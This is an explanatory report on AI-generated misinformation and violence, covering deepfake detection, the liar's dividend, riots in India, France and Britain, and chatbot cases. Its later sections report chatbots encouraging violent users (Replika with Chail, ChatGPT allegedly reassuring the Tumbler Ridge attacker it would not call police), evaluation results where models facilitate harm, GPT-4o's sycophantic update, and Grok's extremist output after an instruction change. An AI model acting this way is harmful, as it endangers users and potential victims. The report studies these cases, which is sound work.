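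They also doubted that AI's better quality would help much. People could already forge a photograph with editing software, and those who spread falsehoods seldom needed to. A genuine picture with a false caption or real footage that has been cut or slowed down often works. Researchers call these *cheap fakes*. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make the deceptive items among their 78 without AI, for example by hiring an actor or an image editor, and found that it was usually modest.

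In an experiment, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text headline. The video deceived many viewers, but no more than the audio clip or the headline did.

People also share images they know are fake. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an AI-generated picture of a girl holding a puppy in a flood circulated as evidence that the Biden administration had failed the victims. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter, shared it while acknowledging it was fake. During the US government shutdown of 2025, anonymous users posted AI-generated videos of people abusing food aid, and some commenters said the clips were useful even though they were AI. A fact-check is of little use when someone shares an image because it expresses what they already think.

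Ferrara accepts that fraud, propaganda and defamation are much older than AI, but argues that AI reduces the skill and time each fake requires. A forger can now make thousands of versions, see which one gets the best response, and match the style of a particular community or institution. The resulting fakes have fewer of the small mistakes that would make their targets suspicious. Ferrara does not measure how much more often tailored fakes succeed, and in the British chatbot experiments personalisation added little.

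Advertising is a bigger problem for the sceptics, because their argument about demand applies best to websites people choose to visit and posts they choose to share. A campaign can pay to put a fabricated speech in front of people who never looked for it. The sceptics can answer that the campaign would otherwise have bought a different attack, but that answer works only if the fabricated speech is no more persuasive than the attack it replaced.

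Early in a crisis, or in a local race that few journalists cover, people may also want information that no trustworthy source has published yet. Chatbots seem to have cited the Pravda network's sites largely because of a similar lack of reliable sources.

The sceptics are probably right that more false articles, on their own, will have little effect on voters. But they wrote before the midterms, when almost nobody was paying to show AI advertisements. Their case is weakest when a campaign pays to show a realistic fake of a little-known candidate, just before the vote, to people who have heard nothing else about that person.

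### How well people recognise fakes

More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers on human detection of deepfakes and found an average accuracy of about 55.5%, not clearly better than guessing. Many of those studies used fakes from older models, so people may do worse now.

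Poor detection can lead people to believe fakes, but it also leads them to reject real recordings. Suppose, in an invented example, that a voter sees 1,000 political clips, of which 20 are fake, and judges 60% of each kind correctly:

fakes the voter suspects: 60% of 20 = 12

genuine clips the voter suspects: 40% of 980 = 392

Of the 404 clips that the voter suspects, 392 (97%) are genuine. If half the clips were fake, the voter would suspect 300 fakes and 200 genuine clips, so 40% of those suspicions would be wrong. While fakes are still rare, telling people to be more suspicious can easily do more harm than good, unless they also get better at distinguishing fakes from genuine clips.

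People can mistake real footage for a fake even when no one has lied to them about it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, some people mistook a real video of Netanyahu for an AI fake. He then posted another video to show that he was alive.

### The liar's dividend

A public figure can also exploit such doubts on purpose. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend* in *Deep Fakes* (2018). Once people know that software can fabricate a convincing recording, someone caught on a genuine one can more plausibly call it a fake. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake or prove that anyone else did. Chesney and Citron saw that teaching the public about deepfakes makes this excuse more believable.

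FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 85% of Americans in a March 2026 Marist survey expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians keep more support when they dismiss true stories as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a politician's real scandal. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The researchers compared this group's support for the politician with support among people who had seen a different response or none.

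The researchers tested two versions of the excuse. One appealed to uncertainty by saying that it is hard to know what is true nowadays, and the other appealed to loyalty by blaming the story on the politician's opponents. When the scandal appeared as text, both versions raised support by around 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations, among both supporters and opponents. Lying also raised support more than apologising or saying nothing.

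The excuse mostly failed when there was video. People who had watched the politician say the offending words were much less willing to accept that the story was false. The false denials also did not lower general trust in the media, so the damage was limited to that story.

The video result offers little reassurance, because Schiff and colleagues had released a draft of the paper by August 2023, when most people had seen few convincing AI videos of politicians. Viewers who have since watched dozens of them may be more willing to believe a claim that a video is fake. Researchers need to repeat the experiment with current audiences.

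The text result is also weaker evidence about AI than it may appear. Politicians could call a newspaper story false long before deepfakes existed, and readers need no knowledge of AI to believe the denial. The experiments clearly show that false denials can benefit politicians, but not how much of that benefit is due to AI.

People have also tried this excuse in court. Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about self-driving cars might be deepfakes. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the Capitol riot of January 2021, suggested that evidence against his client might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted Reffitt. A court can examine the original file and question the person who made the recording, whereas voters usually see a copy on a phone and have nobody to ask about it.

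### Macron's remarks on the French riots

A politician can raise doubts about footage without telling an obvious lie. In October 2026, protests over living costs in France led to rioting and looting, and Trump claimed without evidence that Muslim migrants were responsible. On 21 October, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said. He said some leaders had naively repeated such content.

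*Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Macron did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. His claim had some basis, since *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) identifies at least one widely shared picture as a fake. Macron also spoke of the looting as real, so he was not denying that the riots had happened.

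Macron's remarks are therefore not a clear example of the liar's dividend, which requires someone to dismiss genuine evidence. But he did not say which images he meant, so viewers could apply his warning to any clip, including authentic footage of a burning shop. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) argues in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that officials who call images fake should identify them, explain how they checked, and correct themselves if they are wrong. That seems a reasonable standard, and Macron could have met it with little effort. It is unknown whether his words made anyone doubt real footage.

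### Trust in news

Some experts fear that repeated exposure to fakes will lead people to give up on evidence. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude that they cannot know what to believe, and so believe nothing. The political scientist Sarah Kreps gave Axios another reason, that constant vigilance is tiring. Assuming that everything is fake until someone proves otherwise takes less effort than checking each clip. Ferrara argues that such blanket suspicion could be rational.

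Surveys of trust in news do not yet show a sudden collapse. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years, even though AI image and video generators had improved greatly in that period. In the United States, Gallup found in 2025 that 28% of people had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. This was a record low, but the decline began decades before generative AI.

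These surveys measure trust in news organisations, but people may keep trusting a newspaper while doubting every video they see on social media. Some may even rely more on familiar outlets because they no longer trust their own judgement of what is real. Researchers could measure this doubt better by showing people a mix of real and generated clips every year and recording how often they reject the real ones.

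## Has generated content incited violence?

Plenty of generated content calls for violence or stirs up hatred, so incitement in the working sense has certainly happened. Showing that any of it caused an attack is much harder. Police in India blamed AI videos for clashes over a mosque in September 2026, and fakes spread widely during riots in France a month later, but nobody has compared people who saw this content with people who did not. Researchers who made similar comparisons for radio and Facebook found that inflammatory media can add to violence that has other causes.

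### Hate radio in Rwanda

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. He used differences in radio reception between villages, which arise because a hill between a village and the transmitter can block the signal. The position of these hills has little to do with how violent the villagers are. A simple comparison of listeners with non-listeners would have been unreliable, because people who already hated the Tutsi may have been keener to tune in.

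He used engineering software to predict how much of each village had reception. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for the killings. He then compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, a small administrative area, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. In simplified form, he estimated:

log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + village characteristics + commune effect

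An increase of one standard deviation in reception of the station that called for genocide raised participation by 12–13%. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so access to radio alone does not explain the result.

Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had reception. Counting both effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to the station, roughly 10% of the total. His figures imply that the share was much higher in the militias than among other civilians:

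militias: 6,000 from local reception + 16,000 from neighbouring villages = 22,000 of 77,000, or 29%

other civilians: 51,000 − 22,000 = 29,000 of 432,000, or 7%

Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face, so people can act on propaganda they never heard.

Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could receive RTLM but not who listened, and radio ownership averaged only 34%. Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* criticizes the estimate, arguing that researchers cannot substitute availability for listening unless they know a population's media habits well. This is a fair warning, but random errors in the measure would normally make an effect look smaller, not create one. Like an intention-to-treat effect, the estimate includes people who never tuned in.

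In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus examined the reach, timing and content of RTLM's broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators. He rejected the common view that the station was a primary cause of the genocide, and argued that its messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. The political science site Good Authority points out, in *rhetoric and violence in the rwandan genocide ii*, that the village comparison cannot disprove this. Every village was in a country whose government was already organising massacres. The comparison shows what radio added under those conditions, but not what it would have done in peacetime.

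RTLM also had an authority that few AI fakes have. Its broadcasters made clear that the government would not punish killers and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Listeners had good reason to believe this, because the army and militias killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. An anonymous account can use a model to copy the station's insults, but it cannot credibly promise impunity or threaten people who refuse to take part.

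### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied peacetime Germany and found that hostility to refugees on Facebook predicted attacks on them, more strongly in municipalities where more people used social media. They measured the hostility from posts about refugees on the page of the AfD, a far-right party. An early version of the study covered 3,335 attacks over two years and accounted for local wealth, far-right support, the number of refugees and past hate crime, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018).

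The pattern alone does not prove that the posts contributed to the attacks. A crime by a refugee might provoke both angry posts and attacks, and towns with heavy Facebook use might react more strongly for some other reason. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook and internet outages, when the news was the same but people could not see the posts. The 2019 version of *Fanning the Flames of Hate* reports that outages completely removed the link between social media and hate crime, and that posts on subjects other than refugees had no such effect.

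This is strong evidence that access to social media contributed to the attacks, but it does not show how. An outage stops people from organising as well as from reading, and either could explain the fall. Müller and Schwarz also measured local Facebook use indirectly, by how many people followed Nutella's German page. They describe social media as a way for violent crime to spread, which is a narrower claim than saying it created the hostility.

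AI could be used to produce more posts of this kind. But they were easy to write without AI, and we cannot tell from the study whether more posts would have led to more attacks.

### What UN investigators found in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. About 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It added that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. The investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective.

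Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the mission, had told reporters earlier that year that social media played a "determining role". The investigators were more cautious in their written report, where they asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence and regretted that the company could not give them data on hate speech in Myanmar. They had clear evidence of hateful content and of atrocities, but no comparison that could separate Facebook's contribution from other causes.

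The army's role makes the effect harder to estimate, because soldiers under orders do not need to be incited by Facebook posts to attack a village. The posts may have done more to make other people accept the violence.

Posts may have had a more direct effect in Mandalay in July 2014. A false accusation that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook, and two men died in the riots that followed. The authorities blocked Facebook and imposed a curfew at about the same time. The violence subsided, but nobody can tell which measure worked.

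### Four questions about cause

These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone blames generated content for violence:

1. Did the content appear before the violence?
2. Did the people who took part see it, or hear about it from someone who had?
3. Did they have a real grievance anyway?
4. What would probably have happened without it?

Content that appeared only after a riot began cannot have started the riot, but it may have prolonged it. Content may still have had an effect where people had a real grievance, since people who are already angry may be the easiest to provoke. But the grievance makes the fourth question much harder to answer.

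### The Ujjain mosque clashes

Authorities in Ujjain, a Hindu pilgrimage city in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, wanted to remove part of a mosque called the Shahi Masjid to widen roads for Simhastha, a festival due in 2028. The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026) reports that a court cleared the partial demolition 19 days before the clashes, and that protests began on Saturday, 26 September. On Sunday night the mosque's committee and Muslim religious leaders reportedly agreed to remove the affected part themselves. Protesters went home, and the administration reportedly withdrew its earthmovers.

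The agreement did not keep the peace for long. At about 9.30 on Monday morning, police tried to disperse a group of men near the mosque. Several groups reportedly threw stones, and police used tear gas and force. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026) reports that six police officers were hurt. IANS's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid issue already resolved* (2026) reports that the city's Qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, urged people to ignore rumours and said the dispute was over. But later that day, a large group of women gathered at the mosque to demand that the work stop.

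Police blamed social media, saying that misleading messages and AI-made pictures and videos had contributed to the unrest, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Some posts compared the work with the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992. In Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), the allegation about AI appears to concern two accounts. Police also described posts that were ordinary calls to gather, which do not require AI.

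Several of the police claims look less straightforward beside the other reports:

| What police said | What else was reported |
|---|---|
| Posts falsely claimed that the whole mosque was coming down | Only part was to go, but its reported size ranged from 36 to 160 square feet, and it included a minaret and a prayer room |
| One man posted that police had arrived with an excavator | The administration had brought earthmovers to the site, then reportedly withdrew them overnight |
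| Young men came from outside the city to cause trouble | Local protests had been going on since Saturday |
| Two accounts shared fabricated AI videos | The news reports do not say when the clips appeared or how many people watched them |

The larger size comes from Batta (2026), in *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal*, and the smaller, nine feet by four, from the administration's measurements. Batta also reports that part of the 120-foot minaret fell on the mosque and damaged it during the work. Officials called this an accident. Any residents who believed the posts were wrong about a plan to demolish the mosque, but the work did put it at risk, as they had feared.

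By 1 October, police had accused 34 people and arrested 24, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026). They had also had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked. That figure covers accounts that shared inflammatory posts of any kind or viral material about the unrest, so it does not measure the amount of AI content. Police had publicly blamed the inflammatory material before they knew who had made it or passed it on, and they were still trying to find out. They also had an interest in this explanation, because it drew attention away from how they and the administration had handled the dispute.

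On the first question, some calls to gather came before the stone-throwing, but there had been protests before the calls that police dated. The timing of the AI clips is unclear. The second question is also open, although police were examining the suspects' phones, which might show who had watched what. The grievance was plainly real, and some protest would almost certainly have happened without AI, because one already had. Nobody knows whether there would have been a clash without the fake videos.

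### The French riots

The order of events is clearer in France. Protests over education funding and the cost of living turned into widespread riots on 17 October 2026. The next day, an X account posted an AI-generated picture of an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly after rioters had robbed them. The picture therefore could not have caused the rioting on the 17th.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) traces the story behind the picture to a journalist on the French news channel BFMTV, who said on the night of the riots that he had read about the robbery in a police message. Nobody had verified the claim. The generated picture looked like proof of a rumour that television had already spread.

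Other fakes blamed migrants for the unrest. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, Lee and Summers describe an AI video of "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower, which had more than six million views on X. They also found real footage with false captions, including clips of thieves in a Los Angeles sports shop in 2023 and street vendors in Madrid. These clips supported much the same story as the AI video, so removing every generated fake would still have left people with misleading evidence.

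The fakes could have worsened later nights of rioting in France, but the more obvious danger was revenge against migrants. Many of the posts were in English, so they may also have angered people outside France. President Macron complained about AI images of events that never happened, but he did not link any of them to a particular attack. To find such a link, researchers would need to check whether attacks on migrants rose after the fakes spread, including in other countries.

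### The British riots of 2024

The false claim that preceded the 2024 riots in Britain was an ordinary rumour. On 29 July a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users soon gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and said he was an asylum seeker. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X by the following afternoon. That evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport, and riots spread to other towns over the next week.

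AI images also circulated, including one from an account called Europe Invasion that had about 900,000 views, *The Guardian* reported. It showed bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. Few viewers would have taken it for a news photograph, but it portrayed Muslims as a threat to children while people were grieving for three murdered girls. The Dangerous Speech Project treats this kind of portrayal as a hallmark of dangerous speech.

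The false name is more likely than the AI picture to have been a cause, since it spread quickly and gave people a reason to attack a mosque. Even so, correcting it did not end the riots. On 1 August a court allowed the press to name the suspect, who was born in Cardiff, yet some of the worst violence came that weekend. On 4 August rioters tried to burn a hotel near Rotherham that housed asylum seekers. The correction may have come too late, or many rioters may not have cared whether the claim was true.

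Later inquiries also found several causes. The police inspectorate for England and Wales pointed to deprivation, migration policy and falling trust in the police as well as online content. The Children's Commissioner for England interviewed 14 children whom police had charged over the riots, and many described curiosity, excitement or hostility to the police. The sample is small, and children facing charges had a clear incentive to play down racist motives, but their accounts are still a reason not to assume that everyone at a riot acted on the most widely shared post.

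### Hateful images and extremist groups

Some generated content could encourage violence gradually, without being linked to a particular riot. In 2025 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, published a study of 1,326 AI-generated images and videos that targeted Muslims in India. They came from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram and drew 27.3 million interactions. They included sexualised pictures of Muslim women, conspiracy theories, and violent scenes in an attractive, stylised form.

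The study shows that people use AI to make hateful images and that these images can reach a large audience. It did not test whether viewers became more hostile. Interaction counts can include complaints, and a collection of hateful posts cannot show what share of all the content people see is hateful.

European political parties have also used generated images in campaigns against migration. AI Forensics, a European research group, found 51 unlabelled AI images in French parties' campaigns for the two national votes of 2024, and some illustrated warnings about migrants. A picture of an imaginary crowd of migrants can make the group look dangerous even if it deceives no one about a real event. Most viewers would probably need to see many such images before their views changed, and a police investigation into one attack would be unlikely to detect that gradual effect.

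Extremist groups have also been experimenting with generated content. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist material, had archived more than 5,000 pieces of it from extremist channels. It considered the groups' use of AI to be at an early stage and the amount small compared with their total output. Islamic State supporters released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

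Extremist groups seem to get much the same benefits from AI as covert influence campaigns do, mainly cheaper production and translation. There is much less evidence linking AI-generated content to violence. Someone who plans an attack may have watched AI propaganda along with hundreds of human-made videos, spoken to other extremists and held the same views for years. A generated clip on the attacker's phone would show that they had been exposed to it, but not that it changed what they did.

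### Starting violence or making it worse

There is much stronger evidence that media can make violence worse than that it can start violence where there was little risk before. Rwanda had a government organising massacres, and Germany already had people willing to attack refugees. Ujjain had a disputed demolition, and the French fakes spread after the riots began. The Mandalay rumour and the false name in Britain come closest to being triggers, but both were claims made by people, and they reached audiences already hostile to Muslims.

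It remains unproven that AI-generated content even aggravates violence. It is plausible, because the German and Rwandan studies show that inflammatory messages can increase violence, and nothing suggests that people respond only to messages written by humans. But a generated clip adds to the danger only if it is more provocative than the material it replaces, reaches more people, or appears sooner. In France, false captions on old footage served a similar purpose. AI is more likely to matter when no suitable footage exists, since a model can produce a picture of the exact event a rumour describes.

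The lack of proof should offer little reassurance. Researchers have studied few of these events in detail, police and platforms hold most of the useful data, and image and video generators have improved greatly since 2024. Even a small effect could lead to deaths in a country where tensions are already high.

### How to test it

Researchers could not ethically show inflammatory fakes to randomly chosen towns, but a platform could randomly choose which places to protect from them. If it wanted to limit the spread of AI-generated clips about religious violence and could not do so everywhere at once, it could choose at random which districts get the limits first. One group of districts would keep the ordinary feed, a second would get limits on AI-generated clips, and a third would get limits on all inflammatory clips, AI-generated or not.

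If violence fell in the third group but not in the second, AI would probably be adding little to what people already shared. The platform's records would show whether users replaced the missing AI clips with old footage. Independent monitors should count the violence, because police may look harder for online causes in some places than in others. The districts would have to be fairly large or well separated, because in Rwanda much of the effect on militias came from neighbouring villages.

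The main difficulty is that violence is rare. A standard rule for the size of such a trial is:

district-months needed per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the average chance of violence in a district in one month, and *d* is the difference the researchers hope to detect. In an invented example, 2% of districts normally have a violent incident each month. If limiting AI clips cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,400 district-months per group to detect the change, or around seven months with 350 districts in each group. If the limits cut it only to 1.8%, they would need about 75,000 district-months per group, or nearly 18 years. Both figures are too low, because violence tends to recur in the same places.

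A trial on one platform in one country could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss one the size of RTLM's. To detect an effect that small, several platforms would have to run the same trial in many countries, or researchers would have to combine results from outages and temporary blocks, as Müller and Schwarz did for Facebook.

A cheaper study could use the phones that police seize after a riot. With legal safeguards and, where possible, consent, researchers could compare the suspects' viewing histories with those of neighbours of the same age who stayed at home. In Ujjain, this could show within weeks whether the people who threw stones had been more likely to see the AI videos. It would not prove that the videos influenced the stone-throwers, because people looking for a fight may also look for videos that justify one.

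## Can chatbots or fake crowds instigate harmful acts?

Content can set off a harmful act without publicly calling for one. A chatbot may encourage a user in a private conversation, or a fake video may convince people that thousands of others are already on the streets. A chatbot encouraged a man who broke into Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, but he had formed his plan months before he started using it. The evidence on fake crowds is weaker. A simple model of riots explains how they could work, but nobody has shown that AI videos of invented protests led anyone to join a real one.

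### The Windsor Castle intruder

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle came across a 19-year-old in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow. The intruder, Jaswant Singh Chail, said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, gives the order of events:

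- **Early 2021:** Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in India.
- **9 November:** He buys the crossbow.
- **2 December:** He joins Replika.
- **5 December:** He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks whether it still loves him.
- **11 December:** He says he will probably die. The chatbot replies that it wants to prevent this and that his purpose is to live.
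- **22 December:** He asks whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassures him that this would be all right.
- **24 December:** He says that he will die the next day. The chatbot answers that it would never let that happen, but agrees that they would be united in death.

The chatbot cannot have given Chail the idea, because he had the plan and the weapon before he joined Replika. It may still have strengthened his resolve. A psychiatrist who treated him thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed with much of the diagnosis, but also thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions.

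The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered its message that his purpose was to live, and gave himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai before his arrest, over 200 a day. He received a nine-year sentence. The court record includes only a tiny selection of those messages. They show that the chatbot encouraged him, but not that he would not have acted without it.

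### Encouragement, use and failure to warn

News reports often group later cases as attacks linked to chatbots, but the allegations differ. A chatbot may have encouraged an attacker or only answered questions, as a search engine might. Its developer may also have known about the danger and failed to tell the police.

| Case | What the chatbot or its developer allegedly did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
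| Explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | ChatGPT answered questions about explosives | Police statements |
| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT gave the gunman advice | Criminal investigation of OpenAI |
| Killing of a woman by her son in Connecticut, August 2025 | ChatGPT agreed with his delusion that she was plotting against him | Lawsuit by her estate |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, and OpenAI did not warn police | Lawsuits by victims and the province |

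The Tumbler Ridge case is the most serious of these. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in this small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

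The evidence of encouragement comes from complaints filed by victims' families. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the conversations made public in December. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the exchanges as alleged in the complaints. When the user wrote that she thought about a mass-casualty attack, ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intention to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In another exchange, it allegedly told her that she had gone beyond fantasy and that this was dangerous. But when she raised the possibility of attacking a shopping mall, it allegedly assured her it would not call the police.

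The complaints also describe repeated discussions of how people online would see her after a mass shooting. These conversations evidently continued after OpenAI closed her first account, since one took place about two months later, six months before the attack.

Lawyers chose these excerpts to support a claim, so they don't reliably show how often ChatGPT tried to dissuade her. If they are accurate, ChatGPT identified the danger in what she wrote and continued the conversation. That is a serious failure, but she was already describing violent fantasies in the earliest exchange that Johnson reports. As with Chail, the chatbot more likely reinforced the idea than introduced it.

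The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police would stand even if ChatGPT had refused every request. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Seven families sued that month, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders had vetoed this. The new lawsuits also allege that OpenAI's public affairs chief took part in the decision, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has sued as well, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

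A warning would have given the police a chance to intervene, but nobody knows what they would have found or done. These cases also don't show how common such attacks are. Bond counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms. People sue after serious harm, so court files don't record users whom a chatbot talked out of violence.

### How chatbots respond to violent thoughts

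For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in about a sixth of these cases and encouraged the thoughts in a third.

These are alarming proportions, but they describe people whose conversations had already gone badly. Nearly nine in ten of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. To see whether newer models do better, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 excerpts from the same collection and had each model write its own reply to every user message. Another model then judged the replies. The harm scores combine violence with self-harm:

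| Replies | Facilitated harm | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Under 1% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 11.6% | Not given |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not given | 5.0% |

The original conversations are a misleading baseline because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, it facilitated harm in only 6.7% of replies. Compared with this fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 still looks much better and Grok 4.20 looks worse.

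GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when it received more of the earlier conversation. Most safety tests use short exchanges, but people in crisis may talk to a chatbot for weeks. However, the newer models were continuing conversations that an older model had already steered, so the test cannot show whether they would have let a conversation reach that point.

In a different test in late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to see whether chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses,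 while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76%.

The CCDH test measured practical assistance, so it is closer to the Las Vegas case than to Chail's. A chatbot can give such assistance without making anyone more willing to attack, or encourage someone without providing any. Neither a test of assistance nor a test of encouragement includes a real person deciding whether to act.

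### Rare failures among a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, so even a rare failure will happen many times. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. Few of them would have been dangerous to others.

A rough formula for violence is:

extra attacks = users × share who voice violent intent × share of those encouraged × added chance that each one attacks

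In an invented example, one user in 10,000 voices violent intent in a year, the chatbot encourages 5% of them, and encouragement leads one person in 1,000 to carry out an attack they would not otherwise have made:

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 extra attacks a year

But chatbots also discourage people. If the chatbot discouraged half of the same users, and this stopped one in 1,000 of them from attacking, it would prevent 50 attacks. There would be 45 fewer attacks overall, even though victims' families could point to five cases in which the chatbot had made things worse. Nobody has measured how much a chatbot's reply raises or lowers the chance of an attack, so the overall effect could be more attacks or fewer.

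Five attacks scattered around the world would be terrible for the towns concerned, but they would not obviously amount to societal harm. The case for calling the harm societal is stronger if the failures have a common cause. A billion people get advice from different friends but share a small number of AI models, so a flaw in one model can affect millions of conversations at once.

### When one change reaches every user

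In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company later said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Two episodes involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began with changes to its instructions. In one, on 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users had asked about unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish them and to monitor Grok around the clock.

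In a second, worse episode in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent fantasies about a named man. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and included instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. As a result, extremist posts tended to get extremist replies.

Many of Grok's replies in July were public, and some met the working definition of incitement. There is no good evidence that either episode led anyone to commit violence. The May messages probably persuaded few people, since they were obviously off topic and Velez and colleagues found that even a subtler hidden argument had little effect over eight weeks.

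The episodes matter more as evidence of how easily a chatbot's output can be controlled. A few lines of instructions changed what Grok told people across X within hours. Users noticed both changes almost immediately because they were crude. A slight increase in how readily a chatbot agrees with angry people would be much harder to spot and could affect many more conversations before anyone corrected it.

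### How a false report could start a riot

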